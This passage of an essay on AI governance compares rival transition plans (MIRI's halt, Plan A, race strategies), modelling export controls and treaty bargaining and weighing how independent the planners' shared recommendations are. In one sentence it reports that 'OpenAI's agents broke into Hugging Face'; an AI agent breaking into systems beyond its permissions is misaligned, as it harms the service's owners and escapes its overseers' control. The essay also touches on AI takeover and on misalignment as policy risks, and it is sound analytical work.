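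The usual reply to the objection is that stopping without research leaves no safe way to end the pause. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that a complete pause could collapse, or a secret project could undermine it. Alexander adds that better chips and algorithms might eventually let an ordinary academic laboratory build dangerous AI. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other risks that aligned AI might reduce. If the pause ended before anyone had solved alignment, developers would face the same problem with better hardware.

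Scher and colleagues largely accept the need to fund alignment research, since their halt cannot end safely until the field is mature. The rival plans differ on whether AI development should continue while researchers do this work. Kokotajlo says Plan A would allow its pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but he does not think the world is on course to use that option. His overall view is that researchers will not solve alignment in time.

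## Agreement on means without agreement on ends

Someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to race ahead can support the same budget for alignment research, even though each thinks the other's plan would be a disaster. Legal and political theorists have long studied such agreements, mostly among people who disagree about morality or religion, and their work helps explain which ones last.

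### Agreeing without a shared theory

People can accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper principles behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may agree to protect endangered species even though one feels a duty to nature, another values stable ecosystems and a third hopes to find new medicines. Judges rely on such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly and cannot first settle what justice is.

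Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. They may all favour racial equality, for instance, but split over affirmative action. AI planners often agree in this way. They support security and transparency but disagree about which attackers to keep out and who should read the disclosures. Such agreement gives officials much less guidance than a judge's verdict does.

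In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, or truce. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. In a truce, each side keeps to the terms only while it has nothing to gain by breaking them. The test is whether a group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy.

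Rawls was writing about principles of justice, and hardly anyone values a chip registry for its own sake, so the shared measures are not an overlapping consensus in the full sense. His test is still useful because it asks whether each side would keep supporting a measure if it gained power. If supporters of a race took power, they would probably keep funding alignment research, since they need systems that do what they intend, but they would have little reason to keep admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres. A truce, which each side keeps only while it serves its interests, can still be worth having. Any AI treaty between the United States and China would probably be a truce, so its terms would have to ensure that neither country gains by cheating.

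### An argument for cooperation on AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They argued that researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with long-term dangers from much more capable systems would influence governments more if they acted together. One precedent they cited was the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. By agreeing on concrete policy goals, these scientists helped to prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

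Stix and Maas set two conditions for this kind of agreement. The underlying dispute must look impossible to resolve soon, and a shared practical problem must need urgent attention. They suggest several candidates, including limits on military AI and norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. Rules against AI tools that secretly shape people's opinions could also win support both from people worried about commercial surveillance and from people worried that a future generation might use such tools to make its own values permanent.

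Stix and Maas also list weaknesses of such agreements. The parties may not know where their agreement ends, so it could collapse suddenly as AI changes. People who settle quickly on one policy may cut short a debate that would have led them to a better one. And if they agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", they give up the debate without gaining a usable policy. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme that names the safety tests.

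The argument is harder to apply to rival transition plans. The groups that Stix and Maas discuss have different priorities, but a policy that helps one seldom defeats the other. But if a shared measure helped someone win a race to superintelligence, it could completely defeat the aim of those who support a halt. The two conditions are also open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think catastrophic misalignment is urgent, and it may become clear within a few years whether AI can automate AI research. An agreement that depends on this uncertainty could then fail just when governments needed it.

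### Where agreement breaks

Planners who agree on a measure may disagree about what to use it for. Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material. An agency that located a Chinese data centre could pass the information to treaty inspectors or to officers planning a cyberattack. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of sabotage could therefore both vote to fund the agency, though they would want it to use the information differently.

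Thresholds cause similar trouble. According to Sunstein, legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on vague requirements, such as that rules be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". People outside the bargain then decide what the words mean. Similarly, Fist and colleagues would ask CAISI to define unacceptable risk from automated AI research. One of their illustrative triggers is an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. MIRI's researchers would want to stop long before that point, while a government in a race might treat the discovery as an intelligence asset.

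Control of a measure can also pass to people its supporters did not have in mind. Aschenbrenner's race plan assumed Washington would use its lead for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If Washington does not use the lead for safety, people who helped build it for that purpose cannot take it back.

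Some tools favour one plan even before anyone uses them, because they make that plan easier to carry out. The inference-only package that Marsh proposes for data centres would make a ban on training easier. A law that let the federal government pool private computing power would do the same for a national race. Export controls also favour racing, because they improve the United States' expected outcome from it.

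### Export controls and the bargaining range

Fist and colleagues estimate that existing controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. US companies have access to only about ten times as much computing power as Chinese companies, which buy some approved chips, smuggle others and rent still others through foreign cloud services. Tighter controls could raise the ratio well above 100 and add several months to the US lead, which Fist and colleagues see as extra leverage in negotiations.

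Marsh is less sure about export controls. If the race is zero-sum, anything that improves the US position when talks fail worsens China's. That gives China more reason to accept a deal and the United States less. He sees "significant sign-uncertainty" here, meaning the net effect could be good or bad, and leaves export controls out of the policies he recommends with confidence.

A small model with invented numbers shows how both effects work. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A race has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it does not, the United States has a 60% chance of winning. Without a deal, the expected payoffs are:

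United States: 0.7 × 0.6 × 100 = 42

China: 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28

A deal would cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%, so it is worth 90 in total. The countries can divide this value by bargaining over terms such as chip limits and shares of the benefits. The United States needs at least 42 and China needs at least 28, so both would accept any deal that gives the United States between 42 and 62, including an equal split of 45 each.

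| | Before controls | Controls improve US odds | Controls also make racing safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chance of winning | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe in a race | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| US payoff without a deal | 42 | 56 | 68 |
| China's payoff without a deal | 28 | 14 | 17 |
| Each country's payoff from an equal deal | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| US payoffs that both would accept | 42–62 | 56–76 | 68–73 |

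If the controls improve only the US odds, the range of acceptable deals stays 20 points wide but moves 14 points in the US favour. The United States would then rather race than accept an equal deal. This matters for Plan A, whose scenario has China signing partly because it would gain from an enforced tie. But if Congress would approve only a deal worth 65 to the United States, China would get 25. It would have refused that before the controls, when it could expect 28 from racing, but would accept it afterwards. The controls therefore make a deal more likely if the United States is insisting on favourable terms, and less likely if China is insisting on equal ones.

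In the last column, the longer lead also gives the United States time for safety work, and the bargaining range shrinks to five points. This illustrates Marsh's worry that "derisking a race could shrink the bargaining range". In this model, the width of the range is the total value of a deal minus the total value of racing, so it depends on how dangerous the race is, not on who is ahead. Losing the chance of a deal also matters less when the race is safer, because a deal would have added less value.

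The greater danger is that leaders wrongly believe the race has become safer. If American leaders thought their lead had removed all risk of catastrophe, they would demand at least 80. Chinese leaders who still put the risk at 30% would concede no more than 76, so the two countries would race. If the Chinese estimate was right, both would do worse than they would have under many of the deals they turned down.

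Different assumptions can reverse the effect on each side. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can only race or pause and cannot bargain over terms. If both pause, development becomes safe but the leader remains just as likely to win. With a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that evenly matched states will both join a pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least three-quarters of the value of winning. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 88%, the leader will join however small the harm, but the other state will join only if the harm would be at least about 2.1 times the value of winning.

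The effect of a larger US lead depends partly on what the deal does. A larger lead makes the United States more reluctant to sign a deal that shares the benefits of AI, and makes China more reluctant to sign one that freezes the existing lead.

Neither model includes China's response over time. Marsh points out that chip controls encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Both would make a later deal harder to verify. If hidden chips raised the risk of catastrophe under a deal from 10% to 20%, the range would halve in the first two columns and disappear in the third. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

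Export controls do not belong on a list of low-regret measures, because it is too uncertain whether they help or harm. Marsh prefers a conditional version, in which the United States allows exports of chips with built-in verification mechanisms. It could combine this with tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China would get more chips, and a later deal would be easier for both countries to check.

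### Whether rival plans have compatible goals

In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Caleb Parikh is not convinced that there are many useful intermediate goals that don't conflict, because the usefulness of a policy "often turns on the broader plan". If there are many such goals, making incremental improvements whenever an opportunity arises is a good strategy. He would like people to explain which plan they are working towards and why it could succeed.

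Parikh's five plans are dominance by one country, a moratorium, defences throughout society, international standards with inspections, and joint development by several countries. The conditions he gives for each plan support much of his doubt. Dominance works best with a large lead and requires research secrets to spread slowly. International standards require that no uncooperative country has a large lead, and defences work better when AI spreads quickly. Export controls and secrecy therefore help dominance but make standards and defences less likely to succeed. But dominance, standards and joint development all become easier if AI systems are cheap to secure, so several plans share at least the goal of better security technology.

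The best reply to Parikh is that some measures help governments choose between plans, so they are useful before anyone has chosen. Marsh argues that keeping a deal possible has few drawbacks under any of Plans A to D, and that even a small investment in verification would widen the bargaining range. In the model, the range would also grow, by five points in every column, if better verification cut the risk of catastrophe under a deal from 10% to 5%. A government that decided to race anyway would lose little more than the research money. Marsh suggests that the United States and China begin by agreeing to verify each other's large data centres, without limiting what either may build.

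This reply covers research on verification, a registry of the largest data centres, and alignment research that looks for hidden failures. It also covers government testing and incident reports, provided the findings reach people outside the government's own camp. It does not cover export controls, level 5 security, a global off switch or automated alignment research, which mainly make particular plans easier to carry out. Defences against ordinary criminals and pandemics don't need this reply, since they prevent losses under almost any plan.

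However, states that know too much about a rival's progress are more likely to neglect safety, according to work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that Roussel and colleagues cite. A system that reports only whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit would avoid most of this danger. Publishing how close each country is to automating AI research would leave the danger in place, but citizens and legislators need much of the same information to oversee companies in their own country.

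## Whether the plans are independent sources

Many supporters of the shared measures know one another, read the same reports or have worked for the same organisations. Agreement among six groups of planners that governments should track AI chips would be strong evidence for the measure if each group had reached that conclusion independently, but it would add little to the original argument if all six had taken the idea from one paper.

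Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of a person who steps on several scales from different manufacturers, each of which shows 300 pounds. Any of the scales could be faulty, but different faults would be very unlikely to produce the same number. This reasoning fails if all the scales contain the same faulty part, because agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources could have gone wrong separately.

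### Robustness analysis

Levins (1966) defended this kind of reasoning in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, and philosophers of science have argued about it since. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every mathematical model of an animal population includes false simplifications, so Levins compared models with different simplifications and had more confidence in a result that they shared.

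Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with a simple model of predators and their prey. Over time, the two populations average out at:

average predators = *r* ÷ *a*

average prey = *m* ÷ (*a* × *b*)

*r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, *a* is the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* is the rate at which they turn food into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey. Prey still gain relative to predators when theorists add a limit on the food supply or on the predators' appetite. The simple model also predicts that both populations will cycle regularly forever, but this result disappears once the prey can run short of food. Biologists therefore have more reason to trust the result about pesticides than the one about cycles.

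Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that comparing models is no substitute for observing nature. As Weisberg explains their argument, a result that every model implies must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement does not show that the result is true. Nobody knows whether any of the AI plans describes the future correctly, so the same objection applies to them.

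Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that most models are partly true. They share a core of assumptions and differ in the rest. If a result holds under a wide range of changes to the other assumptions, it probably follows from the core, though scientists still need observations to support the core.

Supporters of chip tracking disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, how hard alignment is and what to expect of China, so the case for tracking does not depend heavily on any one answer. But they all assume that dangerous AI will need large numbers of specialised chips. If better algorithms let people build it on a few ordinary computers, they will all be wrong, and their agreement is no evidence that this won't happen.

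Harris also notes that a person's weight causes the reading on a scale, but nothing comparable connects the truth to a model's prediction. Most recommendations in the AI plans are like a model's predictions because planners derive them from assumptions about the future. A few rest on observed events. Smugglers have taken chips to China and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and both facts hold no matter who cites them or why.

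The philosopher Jonah Schupbach prefers to assess diversity in robustness analysis by which rival explanations it eliminates. He argues that statistical independence does not capture the kind of diversity that matters. On his view, Narayanan and Kapoor's support for government expertise is valuable because it rules out the possibility that only people who fear superintelligence want such expertise.

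### How correlation reduces the count

Climate scientists have measured how much independent information their models contain. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 features of the climate, such as rainfall and temperature. The models tended to make similar errors. After removing the pattern of errors the models shared, Pennell and Reichler estimated that the 24 contained as much independent information as about 7.5 to 9 models. When they left the shared pattern in, one of their two methods gave only three or four.

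Some of the similarity among climate models comes from shared code. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into families. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families supplied about 70% of the models in the latest international comparison, up from 52% in the one before. Giving each family equal weight lowered the models' average estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide by about 0.25°C.

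A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra sources. Suppose *n* equally reliable sources each estimate the same quantity, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging the estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, six sources count as 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7.

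| Number of sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |

When *r* is 0.5, even a thousand sources would count for less than two independent ones. A reader who has seen several similar plans therefore learns more from one very different plan than from another similar one.

The formula is for numerical estimates, but a plan either endorses a measure or does not, so a calculation using odds fits better. Suppose a planner is twice as likely to endorse a good measure as a bad one. Each independent endorsement then doubles the odds that the measure is good, so six multiply the odds by 64. A reader who began by giving the measure a 20% chance of being good should raise that to about 94%. If the six endorsements are copies of one, the odds only double, and the reader should raise the chance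 to about 33%.

Even a doubling may be too generous. Almost anyone will endorse a vague measure such as "better transparency", whether or not it would work, so such endorsements are weak evidence even when they are completely independent.

### Links among the plans

The people and organisations behind the plans have made many of their connections public. The table lists some of them.

| Kind of link | Person, event or document | What it connects |
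|---|---|---|
| Former employer | Thomas Larsen | Did safety research at MIRI, then co-wrote *AI 2027* |
| Former employer | Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner | Both worked at OpenAI before publishing their own scenarios |
| Fellowship | Romeo Dean | Was a fellow at IAPS, which has published proposals on chip tracking and data-centre security, then co-wrote *AI 2027* |
| Fellowship | Nick Marsh | Worked with the AI Futures Project and published a list of US policy priorities on its blog |
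| Author | Scott Alexander | Co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote small parts of Plan A |
| Author | Ryan Greenblatt | Devised a version of the Plans A to D scheme and co-wrote *AI 2040* |
| Workshop | CSET, July 2025 | Brought together Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini, who later worked on the joint essay |
| Shared source | RAND's security levels | Used in *AI 2027*, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard and the Institute for Progress's recommendations |
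| Funder | Open Philanthropy | Commissioned Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of AI governance specialists |

The details about Larsen and Dean come from the biographies that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published with *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he has also recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology that Plan A needs. For the argument that AI could go badly wrong, he refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. This section also covers the Rethink Priorities survey, which is not a plan, because readers might otherwise count it as separate evidence of what specialists think.

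None of these links shows that anyone copied a recommendation or held back a disagreement. People who work on the same problem for years in a small field will meet, change jobs and cite one another. Shared origins also do not always lead to the same conclusions. Larsen once worked at MIRI, but the AI Futures Project rejects the decades-long halt that MIRI is prepared to accept. In climate science, Kuma and colleagues similarly found that the two largest families of models produced a wide range of estimates despite their shared code.

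Because of these links, some agreements have fewer separate origins than they appear to. For example, *AI 2027* uses RAND's scale to describe how well its fictional AI company protects its models, and the SL5 Task Force is named after the scale's top level. If RAND misjudged what it takes to stop a given kind of attacker, everyone who relies on the scale could repeat the mistake.

Of the plans compared earlier, the White House's Action Plan seems the most independent. Government officials produced it to help the United States win the AI race, and it doesn't mention superintelligence. It isn't fully independent, since officials can read the same think-tank reports as everyone else. But when the White House and MIRI support the same measure, a shared fear of superintelligence cannot explain their agreement.

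Narayanan and Kapoor are the next most independent source. They start from a different theory of how technology changes society, and their essay came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. Since then the two camps have debated in public, attended workshops and written an essay together. They said in Asterisk that they were also developing ways to tell which of their two futures is arriving. Their later agreements are therefore less independent than their original essays. But each camp had good reason to look for mistakes in the other's arguments, so a policy both still support has survived some hostile examination.

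The deterrence plan is harder to place, because its writers came from both an AI safety nonprofit and the technology industry.

One can apply the second calculation to groups of related plans rather than to each plan. Chip tracking has support in six of the seven columns in the earlier comparison, which would multiply the odds by 64 if all six were independent. One could reasonably treat MIRI, Plan A and Todd as a single source, because Todd compiled the list from the views of people in the same field. With the deterrence plan, the Institute for Progress and the White House, that would make four sources and multiply the odds by 16. A stricter grouping, which treats everyone except the White House as one source, would multiply the odds by only four.

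Narayanan and Kapoor also support government testing capacity, which doubles its figures to 32 on the looser count and eight on the stricter one. The same is true of alignment research. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows how much more likely a good measure is than a bad one to win an endorsement. But they show why support from one outsider can be stronger evidence than support from several colleagues.

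### A forecast that both camps made

A better way to measure independence would be to collect dated forecasts from each plan's supporters and see whether they make the same mistakes. The joint essay allows one early test, since it includes forecasts as well as policy points.

The essay defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science".

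The two camps had different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long process of learning from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* writers agreed with the forecast "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April 2025.

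The AI proofs of 2026 may have already falsified the part about science, depending on what counts as science and as independent discovery.

Early 2029 is more than two years away, but the forecast can fail before then, because AI is unlikely to lose an ability it already has. Someone could conclude that the forecast has failed if they count the proof of a new theorem as a scientific discovery and think an AI system works independently when it finds the proof itself. A defender could reply that mathematics is not science, or that a system is not independent if people choose its problems and it builds on their work. The second reply is weak, because human mathematicians also build on earlier work and work on problems other people posed, and they still get credit for their discoveries.

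The defence is stronger if independent discovery includes choosing a good question, running experiments and judging the results. A mathematician or AI system that proves a well-known conjecture does not have to choose the question or run an experiment.

On balance, the proofs count against the forecast in mathematics but do not settle it for experimental science or for research in which AI must choose the questions. The forecast about jobs is still open, as is the essay's suggestion that AI might not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website even at the end of 2029.

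If the forecast turns out to be wrong, two camps known for disagreeing about the speed of AI will have made the same mistake, and anyone who treated them as independent sources will have been too confident. The camps reached the forecast by different arguments, but both were looking at the AI systems of 2025. One forecast is far too little to estimate *r*, though, and the writers said only what they thought would probably happen.

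Such a mistake would not undermine most of the essay's policy points. For example, keeping AI away from nuclear weapons is just as sensible if AI improves faster than expected. The mistake would matter more for measures that take years to prepare, such as recruiting government testers, because governments would have less time than either camp thought.

### Shared expertise

Shared origins can also mean shared expertise. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may agree about a patient because their teachers taught them to recognise the disease. Their answers are correlated, but their errors may not be. The *r* in the formula measures only the correlation between errors, and the links among the AI plans cannot show how large that correlation is.

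Philosophers have disagreed about how much such agreement is worth. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, warned novices against simply counting the experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relied on a principle about non-independent experts that is not true in general. A second expert who has learned from the first can still add evidence if they can notice the first one's mistakes and are willing to point them out.

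Supporters of the AI plans openly disagree about export controls and about the strongest security for AI models. Plan A relies on that level of security, but Marsh has doubts about it and the deterrence plan opposes it. These disputes suggest that the planners don't endorse measures merely because their colleagues do, so their agreement on a basic level of security is stronger evidence than a single opinion repeated by several people.

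Shared expertise helps most with technical questions, such as whether a thief could run a stolen model or whether inspectors could find a large data centre. Supporters of different plans may agree on the answers because they understand the technology. But experience at an AI company is much less useful for predicting what a president would do with a chip registry, or how Chinese officials would react to a fortified data centre. Endorsements from diplomats and former regulators would be better evidence on those questions, even if these people knew much less about AI.

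## What nearly all the plans leave out

People with similar training can overlook the same things, and comparing their recommendations will not reveal what they all missed. A reader can look for omissions by collecting measures from critics and from work outside the plans, then checking whether each plan includes a concrete proposal on the subject, mentions it in passing or does not discuss it.

Planners may leave out a measure because they considered and rejected it, or because it lies outside their purpose or expertise. The omission is a blind spot only if their shared outlook kept them from noticing the measure. A published reason for the omission or an admitted gap is good evidence against a blind spot. Silence is weak evidence for one, because writers leave out many things they have thought about.

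The table applies the check to MIRI's halt and Plan A, which would both hold AI back by treaty. It would be unfair to fault a race plan for lacking criteria for ending a halt, since it doesn't include one.

| Candidate measure | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against abuse by whoever carries out the plan | In passing | Concrete but disputed | Considered; partly outside the planners' expertise |
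| Criteria for ending the halt or slowdown | Possible conditions, left open | Stages, with less on the final handover | Admitted |
| Response to partial failure | Concrete for violations, in passing for collapse | Concrete for collapse, little for disputes | Considered and rejected |
| Compensation for losers | Payments for chips | Concrete for citizens; AI companies lose by design | Considered and rejected for companies |
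| Interests of AI systems | Not discussed in the main report | Concrete | Outside MIRI's purpose |
| A real role for other countries | Membership and incentives | Membership and data centres | Possibly a blind spot |

### Abuse by whoever carries out the plan

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They suggest joint international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency, but their main report does not design any of these. They mainly answer that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does little to help legislators draft the law.

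Plan A contains more safeguards. Regulators would have to publish the evidence behind any ban on a training method, and companies in several countries would have the best AI. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, still thinks the plan barely considers how a state could abuse its new powers. He objects that its verification system is designed to catch governments breaking the deal, not mistreating their citizens.

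*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the US president can already commandeer an AI company or block its models with export controls. It argues that monitoring under Plan A would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what the US government can see now.

This answers only part of the objection. As one commenter pointed out, a government uses up political capital when it exercises its existing powers, and it may lose in court. Permanent monitoring equipment would make abuse easier. One of the planners conceded that Plan A involves governments more deeply in AI, and that this is a disadvantage for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

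Another commenter argued that the people carrying out any plan to spread power could choose an otherwise identical plan in which they keep the power, and would have good reason to do so. The AI Futures Project replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of governments, some of them democracies, is much less dangerous than a global dictator. That is true, but the people carrying out the plan would still have an incentive to keep the power, and citizens would have no way to punish either superpower for breaking its privacy promises.

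The planners know this part is weak. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which the AI Futures Project published the day after the scenario, describes domestic governance as further outside the team's expertise and asks other people to design a regulator that industry cannot capture. The gap may still recur from plan to plan if most planners come from AI research and few from constitutional law.

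### When to start and when to stop

A plan can also leave out part of its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if the book is right about the danger, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty also needs reason to believe that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that it must come into force now. The book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the danger.

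Scher and colleagues supply some of the missing argument. They say that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities while the world waits. These are reasons to act early, but not by any particular year.

Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI settle the date by agreeing on a list of events that would make them all more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic. Both sides could sign, since sceptics expect none of these events and worried people expect several. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

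Ending a halt is at least as difficult. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher and colleagues, who leave the details open to debate, add that world leaders may want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and misuse before they lift the restrictions.

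In its list of further work, the AI Futures Project mentions other possible conditions for resuming development, including reliable lie detectors, digital copies of human minds and enhanced human intelligence. These could arrive decades apart, so one government might sign a halt expecting it to last five years while another expects to wait for a more intelligent generation of humans. Governments would find it easier to agree on the criteria for resuming before the halt begins, when they do not yet know who will gain from ending it.

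The criteria should probably include hardware. In an online discussion of the scenario *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter noted that the scenario's version of a halt lets chip factories keep expanding, so ending the halt could cause the same sudden surge as a collapse of Plan A. The commenter would shrink chip production and ban research into more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder plan to make the agreement more acceptable and preserve the use of today's AI.

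Plan A's slowdown ends when people hand important decisions to AI systems. One of its authors said in the same discussion that making AI systems philosophically competent enough for this might be very difficult, and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The team's most detailed account of the handover is in its alignment roadmap, which assumes a company has far less time than Plan A would allow.

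### When part of a plan fails

Plan A's mutual off-switches are a concrete response to the collapse of the whole deal, but the plan offers much less for handling disagreements between members while the deal holds.

The scenario includes such a dispute over continual learning, which would let AI systems acquire new abilities on the job. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on it. American regulators want to ban the method because they test systems before release, and a system that kept learning could become dangerous afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

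The critic who raised the surveillance objection thinks this deal is incomplete because it lacks a procedure for settling disputes. Agreements normally limit the use of brute force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Without such a procedure, any argument over a training method could become a crisis in which each country threatens to cripple the other's economy. The critic adds that radar can detect a nuclear attack, whereas the warning of an AI disaster might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts.

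The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and preferred their loose arrangement, which they think would still improve on the present situation. They rejected this measure, at least for now, but offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

Leaving out a procedure for settling disputes may make the deal easier to sign, because a voting rule that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing. But leaders would then have to invent a procedure during a crisis. The two countries could at least agree in advance on a default, such as suspending any disputed method for six months while experts from both examine it.

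MIRI's agreement is more specific about violations. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail in ways that enforcement cannot fix. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. This could be the most important decision of the halt, and the main report gives no guidance on making it.

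The AI Futures Project wants more research on how quickly past agreements decayed. It also has not decided whether Plan A should limit AI-designed superweapons. Limits could give a military advantage to a country that developed the weapons secretly, but an arms race without limits might destroy the planet.

### Who pays

In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours. The scenario's citizens' dividend more than covers everyone's material needs. Krier notes that the dividend reaches $1 million a year per American in 2035 and doubts the economics, particularly if all the money comes from selling government permits.

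The dividend depends on explosive growth. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3% a year to continue, and calls its own model "relatively scrappy". If AI took many jobs before it produced much growth, workers would need the dividend most when the government could least afford it. But compensation does not have to wait for a treaty. Axios reported in April that Alex Bores, a Democratic House candidate in New York, had proposed an "AI dividend" in response to possible mass job losses (*Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

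Plan A would not compensate AI companies for the heavy losses they would suffer from having to publish their research. Its planners consider these losses an advantage because they would give companies less reason to look for new algorithms, and a discovery can't be undone. The omission therefore looks deliberate, but it makes the plan harder to adopt.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at the evaluation group METR, supports the aim. But the author thinks it would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to destroy extremely valuable intellectual property, and expects governments to settle for outside audits. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would also impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their proposal to buy chips from owners would cover some of the loss, but not the value lost by companies whose share prices assume that AI will keep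 improving.

### The interests of AI systems and later challenges

If AI systems can suffer, a plan that involves running billions of them could do enormous harm even if people remain safe. Most of the plans neglect this question, but Plan A's scenario includes teams responsible for AI welfare, a right for AI systems to refuse unpleasant tasks, payment for their work and the preservation of old models' weights. Todd's list of priorities also mentions the treatment of digital minds.

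Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, had earlier proposed a plan for the welfare of powerful AI systems in *Improving the Welfare of AIs* (2023). The plan assumed no further philosophical progress, and Greenblatt said it had taken only one to four days' work. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests that AI companies commit in advance to particular experiments on AI sentience and to how they would respond to the results.

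The main report on MIRI's agreement does not discuss AI welfare, presumably because the agreement is meant to prevent human extinction. A halt would stop companies from creating more capable systems, but they would keep running existing ones. If those systems have interests, a halt would not protect them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a broader list of challenges. Besides AI takeover and highly destructive technologies, it includes concentrated power, digital minds, control of resources in space, damage to people's ability to reason, and value lock-in, which means making one set of values permanent. Plan A covers much of this list through its supplements on economics, using AI to improve public reasoning, and governing space.

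Critics of the space supplement mostly object to what it proposes. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the supplement would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over resources in space. One commenter asked what would stop religious believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. If competition for status spread the practice, whole societies could lock in their values without anyone planning it.

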